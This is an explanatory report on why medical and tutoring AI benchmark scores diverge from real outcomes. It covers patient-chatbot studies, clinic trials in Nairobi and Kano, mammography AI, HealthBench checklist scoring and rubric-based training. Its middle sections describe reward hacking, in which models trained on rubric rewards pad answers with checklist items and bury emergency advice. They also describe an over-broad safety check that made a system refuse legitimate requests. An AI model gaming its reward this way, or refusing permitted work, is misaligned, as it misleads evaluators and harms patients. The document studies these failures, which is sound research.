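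Some of the failures began with participants leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later. Two participants given the headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the pain had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

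Other failures came at the end of the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% of the conditions correct.

Scores on exam questions did little to predict these results. The researchers selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' accuracy in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Some of the comparisons rest on very few questions (six for tinnitus), but across all the scenarios the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

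Replacing the participants with language models told to act as patients didn't help much either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but how often they did so in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

The study is good evidence that the exam questions leave out part of the task, namely getting the facts from a patient and getting the advice across. It doesn't show whether anyone has tuned a model to the exam or come to define diagnosis as passing it. The participants were also paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms. A real patient might find it easier to remember that the pain came on suddenly, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

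The models were old by the time the study appeared. Its data come from August to October 2024, and all three companies had released stronger models by February 2026. A newer chatbot might ask how quickly the headache started, which would address one of the main problems.

Studies with newer systems haven't settled whether it would. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was, and no patients took part in the conversations. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested models from 2026 with scripted patients. Even over many turns, a fixed script is like an exam question, because it supplies the decisive facts on schedule whether or not the model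 asks for them. For two of its cases, the study therefore added a simulated patient who answered only the questions the model asked.

Some newer studies involve real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every chat. No chat met the preset conditions for stopping it, but the doctors stepped in with corrections or additions in up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot did better or worse than staff would have done. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises work by Cotte and colleagues, who tracked what patients did after using a symptom-assessment platform. The patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. These results are encouraging, but they come from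 a purpose-built symptom checker, which is a different product from a general chatbot. None of these studies repeats the 2024 comparison with a current general-purpose model.

Physicians have the same problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to work through. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

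### Dividing up the gap

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the data from the 1,298-person study to estimate how much of the drop came from each thing the test had taken for granted. They treat the gap between performance in use, *D*, and performance on the benchmark, *B*, as a sum of parts:

*D* − *B* ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

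The analysis starts from the models' 95% score on naming a relevant condition and removes the assumptions one at a time. Each Γ is the change in performance when one assumption no longer holds.

1. They replaced the doctors' complete descriptions with patients' own wording, still in a single message. Performance fell to 83%, a loss of 12 points.
2. They allowed several turns of conversation. It fell to 64%, a loss of 19 more.
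3. They counted what the participants finally answered, instead of what the models had suggested. It fell to 34%, a loss of 30.

The transcripts suggest some reasons why the second step made things worse, even though extra turns give a patient the chance to add missing symptoms. Participants often asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow replies. In two of the conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant gave more details.

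The first two shares depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the test first allowed several turns but kept the doctors' wording. The opening message would already contain every fact, so performance might fall only from 95% to 90% (the 90% is invented to show the arithmetic). Switching to patients' wording would then lower it to 64%. The conversation would account for 5 points instead of 19, and the wording for 26 instead of 12, but the total would still be 31. The assumptions interact because a long conversation does little harm when the first message is complete.

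Raman and colleagues conclude that a better benchmark could deal with the first 31 points by using patients' own messages and longer conversations. The last 30 depend on what people do with the advice, which no set of test items can measure without observing people. Raman and colleagues propose documenting such assumptions on "BenchmarkCards" and testing them in stages.

The split is only roughly even. By the original study's count, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of about 69% of conversations, not 64%. Using that figure, the test conditions account for about 26 points and people's use of the advice for about 35. Users aren't solely responsible for those 35 points. A model that put its most likely diagnosis first and plainly told people to go to hospital might recover some of them, but its developers would need to watch real users to find out.

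### Better notes and the same patients

Clinicians also use these systems while treating patients. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks a clinician's notes during the visit. It runs on GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red signal before continuing. Most of them are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship.

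*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without AI Consult, a decision support tool, across 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Based on these ratings, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients of clinicians without it. That difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

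The raters saw only the notes. If a clinician asks a patient about fever but forgets to write it down, a rater sees a gap in the history, and a tool that prompts the clinician to record it removes the apparent error without changing the care. History-taking did improve the most, with errors falling by 32%. The share of visits that first drew a red signal also fell during the study, from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians were improving their practice. That may be right, but clinicians could also have learned what to write to avoid a red signal, which would be optimisation. Raters couldn't distinguish the two from the notes.

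*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger test of outcomes at the same network. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the interval was wide enough that the tool may have had no effect.

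Reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI. The odds that they judged a diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher than in the control group. Yet the trial found no clear improvement in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs. Reviewers rated about 92% of a sample of 1,000 AI outputs with red alerts as safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of those cases.

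Another reason a health ministry might count the trial as a success is that spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents. The 4 cents excludes the other costs of owning such a system.

Patient outcomes may also be the wrong measure. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a Nairobi clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. With AI Consult checking her work, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day. If she had sent him home, he might have seemed well two weeks later, and the trial's main measure would have recorded no failure. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 days may be too short. But hospital admissions and deaths are so rare in primary care that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them.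 The researchers leave open which outcome a trial of such a general tool should use.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) measured success in several ways. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans. Early in the study a software error always showed the unassisted plan first, so the researchers used only the later 491 visits for these ratings. Academic doctors reviewed the written records of 59 patients, and laboratory tests showed which patients had malaria, a urinary tract infection or anaemia.

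| Who or what judged the plans | Basis for the judgement | Effect of the model's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers | Their own experience of using it | It helped them provide better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic doctors, 59 patients | Written notes and test results | Share of plans with an error fell by 15.8 percentage points |
| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | Had examined the patient | Fell by 3.6 points, which could be chance |
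| Laboratory tests | Whether the condition was present | No more cases caught; fewer unneeded malaria tests, more for the other two conditions |

Judged by the first two rows alone, the tool would have seemed to work. The academic doctors were not necessarily wrong, though. Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic doctors had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks, while the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep up a more aggressive treatment. The 59 cases were also deliberately selected for serious errors or large changes in rating, so the size of the disagreement doesn't generalize to all 660 patients.

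The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Keeping a human in charge is supposed to filter out bad advice, and these workers filtered it only weakly. Participants in the British study had similar trouble choosing among a chatbot's suggestions.

### Three ways to succeed at breast screening

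Success at reading breast X-rays has several definitions, even though the task looks closer to an exam, since the image is complete and the woman either has cancer or doesn't. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, an AI system decided whether each X-ray needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

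A hospital short of radiologists might care most about workload, and interim results in 2023 showed a 44% reduction in scan reading with AI. Success could also mean detecting more cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, with the same rate of false alarms. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. These are closer to what screening is meant to prevent. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% fall that could be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The confidence interval allowed for a rise of at most 18%, so AI met that criterion.

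Detection and interval cancers can come apart because of how researchers calculate the detection rate, or sensitivity:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

If screening finds 100 cancers and 35 more appear later, sensitivity is 74%. Suppose a new method finds an extra 40 that would never have caused trouble, and the same 35 still appear later. Sensitivity rises to 80%, but no woman is better off, and some are worse off because they have treatment they didn't need.

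The published rates imply that screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, while only about 11 fewer were found between screenings. Since the two groups were alike at the start, most of the other 64 or so are probably cancers that would have been found later in the control group, or never. Finding a dangerous cancer two years early is a large benefit, but finding a harmless one leaves the patient worse off. The improvement was in invasive cancers, not in situ cancers, which are more often harmless, so early detection seems the likelier explanation for much of it. Comparing deaths from breast cancer would settle the matter, but that takes many years.

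### Has anyone mistaken the exam for the skill?

Developers cite benchmark scores to support larger claims. Raman and colleagues observe that high scores serve as preliminary evidence that a model is ready for clinical use. Korom and colleagues, seven of whom work at OpenAI, write that the best models often outperform physicians on benchmarks, including HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. They conclude that the main bottleneck is "no longer better models" but putting them to use. This assumes that benchmarks have largely established the models' medical ability. The British study gives reason to doubt that assumption if medical ability includes finding out what a patient has left unsaid.

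That falls short of redefinition, however. The Penda paper concedes in the same passage that gains on benchmarks had not yet produced measurable benefits for patients, and it reports a study of nearly 40,000 visits. Researchers who equated a benchmark score with good care would have had no reason to run that study.

The meaning of the physicians' ratings shifted more clearly after the study. OpenAI's own account called the fall in rated errors "this outcome". The news site iAfrica went further and presented the study as evidence that AI can "improve health outcomes", although the patients' own reports showed no significant difference. One news story doesn't show that doctors or officials have changed their idea of success. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), about the later trial, put the better decisions in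 its headline, but its opening sentence also reported that short-term patient outcomes had not changed significantly.

It is unclear whether hospitals or regulators have accepted exam scores in place of evidence from patients. A hospital tender that required a minimum MedQA score would be good evidence of this, as would a regulator's approval that relied on such a score instead of a trial. Adam Mahdi, one of the leaders of the British study, warned in the University of Oxford's announcement that "we cannot rely on standardised tests alone" to decide whether these systems are safe for the public. He compared the testing they need to clinical trials of new medicines.

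## Health advice scored by checklist

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test language models on conversations instead of exam questions. Each of its 5,000 conversations ends with a message from a member of the public or a health worker, and the model under test writes the reply. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI produced the conversations partly with language models and partly by having people try to provoke mistakes from models, and then selected difficult ones. The test was built with help from 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 different criteria in total.

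HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026. It covers work that clinicians might give a chatbot, such as thinking through a case, drafting documents and looking up research. Physicians wrote the benchmark's conversations themselves, and OpenAI kept 525 of the original 15,079 (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026, *MDIA*). About a third of the 525 came from physicians looking for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

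### What the checklists put back

A HealthBench conversation, unlike an exam question, can leave out facts that matter, and the physician writing the rubric can give points for asking about them. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a version of the test in a UK government collection, lists 594 conversations about noticing missing information and 482 about recognising emergencies. Other conversations test whether a model expresses uncertainty, adapts its language to the reader, or accounts for the care available locally.

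This is a much broader definition of good medical advice than picking one of five diagnoses. Ethan Goh, who led the study of 50 physicians described earlier, told Fierce Healthcare that it was a step in the right direction. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, praised the use of criteria written by physicians.

The test still doesn't involve a patient, though. A model can earn points for asking a good question, but the test ends before anyone answers. When people in Britain used chatbots at home, much of what went wrong happened later, as the conversation continued and they decided what to do.

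Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, accuracy for 33%, awareness of context for 16% and clear communication for only 8%. That balance may help explain why physicians who wrote replies without AI scored just 13% in the original research, as listed by Inspect Evals. With help from models from April 2025, they scored 48%, about the same as the models alone. Physicians may give poor written advice, but a doctor answering a message would seldom cover a dozen separate points, and a patient might not want her to. Physicians can agree that each item on a list is worth mentioning and still prefer a reply that leaves most of them out.

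### How points become a score

An LLM judge, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and the reply and decides whether the reply meets each criterion. A criterion can be worth up to 10 points, according to TechRound, or it can carry a penalty. If *wᵢ* is the number of points for criterion *i*, and *sᵢ* is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *wₘsₘ*) ÷ (sum of the positive *w*'s)

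The benchmark score is the average over all conversations. A reply can make up for missing one criterion by meeting others, as with the imaginary tutoring rubric.

Suppose a 58-year-old man writes that he has had pressure in his chest and pain down his left arm for half an hour. An invented rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 3 points for each of eight smaller items, for a maximum of 34. Two of the smaller items are about what he should do while he waits for the ambulance (sit down and rest, and have someone stay with him). The other six are about looking after his heart, such as giving up smoking and having his blood pressure checked.

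A reply that tells the man to call an ambulance, rest and ask a neighbour to sit with him scores 16 out of 34, or 47%. A reply that includes all eight smaller items but never mentions an ambulance scores 24, or 71%.

A physician who anticipated this could add a 10-point penalty for failing to send the patient to hospital, which would lower the second reply's score to 41%. HealthBench does have penalties, but listing what a good reply should contain is easier than foreseeing every way a reply could go wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to sort the criteria and found that 76.1% of HealthBench's weight goes to things a reply should include. Only 22.5% goes to checking that its content is true or that it avoids something.

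Long replies do well under checklist scoring. OpenAI acknowledged this in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, and began adjusting scores for length. It ran several models at different verbosity settings to estimate how much extra length raises the score. For HealthBench, it now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies.

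| Model | Average reply (characters) | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | HealthBench Consensus, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 95.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 95.7 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score of the five models and the lowest adjusted one. The last column shows scores for a subset of 3,671 conversations, marked on 34 criteria that physicians strongly agreed on, such as whether a reply makes an emergency referral clear. Length hardly affects these scores, and the five models score nearly the same. GPT-5.1's longer replies therefore seem to have gained points on the long checklists without doing better or worse on the criteria physicians most agreed on.

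The adjustment is crude because it penalizes a useful explanation as much as padding of the same length. It also doesn't change how points are added up, so in the chest pain example, the second reply could state its eight items in a few hundred characters and still score higher.

### Building a system for the score

Cruz and Rey-Blanco describe how their company, TietAI, set out to match or beat OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians on HealthBench Professional, using OpenAI's own grader. They built a seven-part system around Google's Gemini models, without retraining a model, and revised it over dozens of versions, checking the score as they went.

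Cruz and Rey-Blanco compared results by medical specialty and found that an early version scored 24% in ophthalmology and 74% in nephrology. They then added specialist components for the three fields where they saw the most to gain. They instructed the component that writes the final reply to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. They also built a safety check for dangerous combinations of drug and patient. Applying it to every kind of request lowered the score by 13.8 points in a trial on 50 conversations, so they limited it to documents such as prescriptions and discharge notes. The finished system scored 62.7, compared with 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, a lead they say is within the margin of error.

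This is clearly optimisation, but much of it may have helped users. Knowing more ophthalmology makes a system better at answering questions about eye care. The broad safety check had led the system to refuse legitimate requests, including one for help in talking to a colleague who believes vaccines cause autism. Another gain of about five points came from giving the system the whole conversation, as users would expect, instead of only the last message. Cruz and Rey-Blanco also call such benchmarks technical proxies that can't replace clinical trials, so they don't seem to have confused the score with good care.

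### Training a model on checklists

Developers can also build the checklist into training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check the result. Health advice has no such check, so researchers have begun to use an LLM judge that scores answers against rubrics, as *ClinAlign* (2026) notes. *Health-SCORE* (2026) takes a related approach and gives the model general health criteria while it writes its answer.

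*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested what this training does to medical answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters, on medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection whose rubrics mostly have 20 to 30 criteria. They scored each answer in the usual way, by adding up its points. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training ran for 300 steps.

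The researchers then measured two scores on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the ordinary HealthBench score, from each conversation's own checklist. *Appropriateness* is the score on the 34 criteria that physicians agreed on, which the researchers had kept out of the training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model along the way, most of the fall came in the first 50 steps.

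Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to nearly 12,000. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in the text. In another case, the model told the user to call emergency services only after more than 2,000 characters.

#### What the reward pays for

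The researchers could see the incentive before they trained anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, changed one thing at a time and recorded how the reward moved on a scale of 100:

- Mentioning a specific item from the checklist, without any discussion of it, added 7.3 points.
- Mentioning only the general topic changed almost nothing (−0.4).
- Recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need also changed almost nothing (+0.3).
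- Deleting the most important piece of advice cost 0.9 points.
- Rewording the answer without changing its meaning added 1.1 points, which gives an idea of the noise.

A model could therefore omit the key advice, name one more item, and score about six points higher. Naming items is also much easier for a small model than judging how urgent a case is.

#### Ruling out other explanations

Answer length was the most obvious possible cause of the drop in appropriateness, so the researchers halved the length limit. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness hardly recovered. The researchers also tried giving more weight to the critical criteria, and then several ways of combining the same criteria other than simple addition.

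| Training of the 4B model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Points added up, critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Criteria grouped and rewritten | 35.0 | 36.8 |

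A penalty for drifting from the original model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but only when the penalty was so strong that the model learned very little.

The choice of judge doesn't explain the fall either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the scores in the table, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, marking the same answers, ranked the differently trained models in nearly the same order. The researchers also showed both judges pairs of answers without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model's medical answers 66% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna did so 94% of the time.

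Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had found a similar reversal in May with a different small model. Three leading models, acting as judges, preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

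The judge used in training can make the problem worse. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the cheap GPT-4o-mini, the model increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. All three stronger judges rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in the medical training and 65% by the end. A better training judge kept this between 15% and 21%, but the preference for the original model's answers remained. Mahmoud and colleagues think the main reason is that rubrics leave out too many possible mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. Both may be right, since a missing penalty does more damage when other points can make up for the mistake.

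#### Grouping the criteria

The repair in the table's last row, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a doctor's work, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it, which is known as conjunctive grouping. If group *k* has total weight *Wₖ*, then

score = sum of *Wₖ* for the groups met in full ÷ sum of all *Wₖ*

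Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

In the chest pain example, the ambulance and the two items about waiting for it would form one group worth 16 points, and the six items on heart health another worth 18. The reply that includes the ambulance still scores 47%, while the one that omits it falls from 71% to 53%. That reply still ranks higher because the group scores are added together. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and give it as a reason why ProRubric recovers only part of the loss. Grouping can also be harsh, since a reply consisting only of "call an ambulance" would score zero.

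The evidence for strict grouping is weaker than the evidence against adding up single criteria. Asking the judge for one overall mark from 1 to 10 worked about as well as ProRubric, and so did giving partial credit within each group. A simpler method got the best result for appropriateness. The researchers trained the model to imitate ready-made answers, each the best of six according to a rubric, and it scored 66.3, well above the untrained model. Its coverage was also about as good as ProRubric's, although it lost 5.7 points on the MedQA exam questions. Using a rubric to choose among finished answers was apparently much safer than letting a model search for whatever the rubric would reward.

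#### How far the result extends

All of these models are small. A version with eight billion parameters showed the same pattern, but it is also much smaller than the systems most people use. OpenAI's models score about 95 on the physicians' agreed criteria. Those scores come from a different grader, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show nothing like the 4B model's collapse. A stronger model can more easily get the important decision right, which would make it less likely to collect minor points instead.

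DeepSeek, rather than a clinician, marked the answers in this experiment. When the researchers compared its verdicts with physicians' earlier ones, its agreement score was 0.62, while the average physician scored 0.65. It did worst on complex responses, scoring 0.45 to the average physician's 0.57, and the trained model's long answers may be the kind it has difficulty marking.

Training with ProRubric also lowers the model's appropriateness score, from 54.1 to 36.8. The researchers reply that the untrained model's cautious answers left out most of the checklist items. Two AI judges working without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric's longer answers were better overall. DeepSeek mostly preferred them to the untrained model's, but GPT-5.6-luna mostly did not.

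Adding up points isn't always harmful. When the researchers trained models for other kinds of task and marked them on four general criteria, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing. They don't know why it rose in writing.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

A checklist can also miss a dangerous mistake in an answer, even when nobody has tuned the answer to the checklist. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* by planting errors in OpenAI's o3 model's answers to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark, LiveMedBench. Another model, which did not see the rubric, put a single error into each answer and left the rest alone. It chose from 13 types of error, including a wrong dose, an invented study and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. The same judge then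 marked both versions against the same criteria.

To check that the errors mattered, Farrow and colleagues showed 117 pairs of HealthBench answers to 12 reviewers: five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two people reviewed each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Reviewers disagreed most about errors such as unnecessary urgency and overconfidence, which may do harm without changing what the patient is told to do.

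On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues calculated how often the original answer scored higher, counting a tie as half a win. A perfect rubric would get 1, and tossing a coin would get 0.5. HealthBench scored highest, at 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. In this sample, HealthBench Professional's rubrics have about two criteria per conversation, compared with about eleven for HealthBench, so they are less likely to cover the fact that changed.

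Rubrics were better at catching errors that a physician could predict, such as recommending the wrong treatment or telling someone with an urgent problem to wait. They were bad at catching wrong doses and numerical thresholds, which the clinicians unanimously considered serious. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high got almost the same score as the safe answer. A physician writing a rubric can't list every number that an answer might get wrong.

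Searching for evidence may help catch errors. Farrow and colleagues took 380 HealthBench pairs with tied scores and had a program check each claim in the answers against search results. The program flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked whether those were real mistakes or false alarms.

These results are strong evidence of omission, but they don't show how often chatbots make such errors on their own. The scores might still rank models correctly if models that cover more of the checklist also make fewer mistakes. In the Scale AI experiment, though, the model trained on checklists covered more but became less accurate.

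### Auditing the criteria

Some of the criteria may be faulty. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had GPT-5.4 check all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional for known types of defect. The model flagged 65.4% as misaligned or rigid, meaning they mark the wrong thing, rest on a false assumption or demand something unnecessarily narrow that the user didn't ask for.

That figure needs a lot of caution. When five models did the same job, a majority flagged 55.9%, and the models agreed only slightly better than chance on which criteria were faulty. No clinician took part in the audit. The definition also fits medicine awkwardly, because good advice often includes things the patient didn't ask for. A man who asks which antacid to buy may need to hear that his pain could be coming from his heart, so there is good reason for a criterion to require that warning even though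 he didn't ask for it.

The audit's better evidence is a test of how the criteria are built. Some criteria give full points if an answer does "at least one of" several things, and others only if it does all of them. Dixit and Hosseini split these into separate items, divided the points among them and had the same answers marked again. Splitting the first kind lowered scores and splitting the second raised them, as expected from the arithmetic. With both kinds split, the scores of six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, but their ranking stayed the same. The change probably doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants to know which model is best, but it does matter to a hospital that sets a minimum score.

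Dixit and Hosseini recommend that benchmark makers write such requirements as separate items. ProRubric does nearly the opposite. Separate items make it easier to see what an answer got right, so they suit a test for studying finished models. They are riskier as a training reward, because a model can earn a few points from one item without meeting the others.

### What OpenAI counts as progress

The experiments are strong evidence that the checklists leave things out and that a model tuned to them can give worse advice. Whether the checklists have also redefined good advice depends on how developers and others talk about and use the scores.

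OpenAI intended developers to work towards HealthBench. Karan Singhal, who runs its health AI team, wrote that the benchmark was meant to "shape shared standards" and give developers an incentive to build better models. In its June 2026 product announcement, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says that physicians help define "what 'good' looks like" and that it measures progress with HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. By its count, more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, so OpenAI's idea of a good answer affects far more people than any one hospital's.

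OpenAI comes closest to redefining success when it says in the announcement that in health "progress means delivering responses that are accurate, understandable" and sensible about when to seek care. This defines progress by the quality of the reply, whereas a patient might define it as getting better, or at least getting to the right doctor. OpenAI cites two measures besides its checklists. A panel of physicians compared 3,500 replies and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above those written by other physicians. Automated monitoring of real conversations found that the rate of replies with a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. Both measures are useful checks on the checklist scores, but they too assess replies.

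A company that runs a chatbot can see the chatbot's answers but usually can't see what happens to the person afterwards, so the focus on answers may only reflect the data the company has. OpenAI also worked with Penda Health on the Nairobi study that asked patients whether they felt better, which suggests that at least some of its staff still see patients' health as separate from the quality of the chatbot's answers.

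Claims about a benchmark result can broaden as others repeat them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians together with HealthBench Professional and reported that its system scored 59.0 on the benchmark, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The Decoder's headline said the chatbot "outperforms doctors on clinical tasks". The tasks were to write replies to conversations that OpenAI had selected, and the replies were marked against OpenAI's rubrics. The article notes that OpenAI built the test and that scores may not carry over to practice. National Law Review's *HealthBench* makes a broader claim, describing the benchmark as establishing baselines for regulatory review and compliance. If a regulator used it that way, the benchmark's definition of success would become part of the rules, but a legal commentary shows only what its writer expects.

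The length adjustment is the best evidence that OpenAI did not reduce usefulness to a checklist score. The company took 13 points off GPT-5.1's score on the grounds that unnecessarily long answers can be less useful to patients and clinicians, which the raw score did not account for. The adjustment also helped OpenAI, because it put GPT-5.5, the model it was releasing, more than five points ahead of GPT-5.1. On the raw score, GPT-5.5 had trailed by almost six.

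## Tutoring: correct answers, good teaching moves and learning

Researchers have mostly scored AI tutors on things that are easier to measure than learning, even though a tutoring company can see whether a pupil gets the next question right. A company that runs a health chatbot, by contrast, rarely finds out whether a patient recovered.

Researchers have used three definitions of a good language-model tutor. At first, the model had to be able to solve the problem. Later, it had to make approved teaching moves, such as asking a guiding question instead of giving the answer. The third and most demanding definition requires that its students learn. The definitions came in this order only for language models, since researchers had long measured what students learned from older tutoring programs, which used hints and feedback written by people.

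### Solving a problem and teaching it

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that solve maths problems well also teach well. Its seven tasks include solving GSM8K word problems, which tests the model's own maths, finding the first wrong step in a pupil's solution, and writing the next message in a tutoring conversation.

A teacher's message has no stored answer to compare it with, so the researchers trained a small language model to judge messages. They used pairs of messages to train it to rank the one with more desirable features, such as a guiding question, higher and to mark down messages that gave away part of the solution. They tested it on 482 examples from online lessons in which an expert had rewritten a novice teacher's message. The model ranked the expert's version higher 84% of the time, while general-purpose models did so less than 70% of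 the time.

A model's teaching score is the share of cases in which the judge preferred its message to the human teacher's.

| Model | Solves the problem | Judge prefers its message | Same, in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, tuned for maths | 88% | 6% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 49% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro, tuned for teaching | 94% | 64% | 66% |

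These figures support the claim that being good at maths isn't enough to make a model a good tutor, but that a model can be both. This is weaker than the trade-off between solving and teaching that Macina and colleagues describe. The two Llama models have almost the same teaching score, although the larger one solves one and a half times as many problems. LearnLM, a Google model, has the best solving score in the table and ties for the best teaching score. The maths-tuned Qwen model presumably writes out the solution, which its training rewarded.

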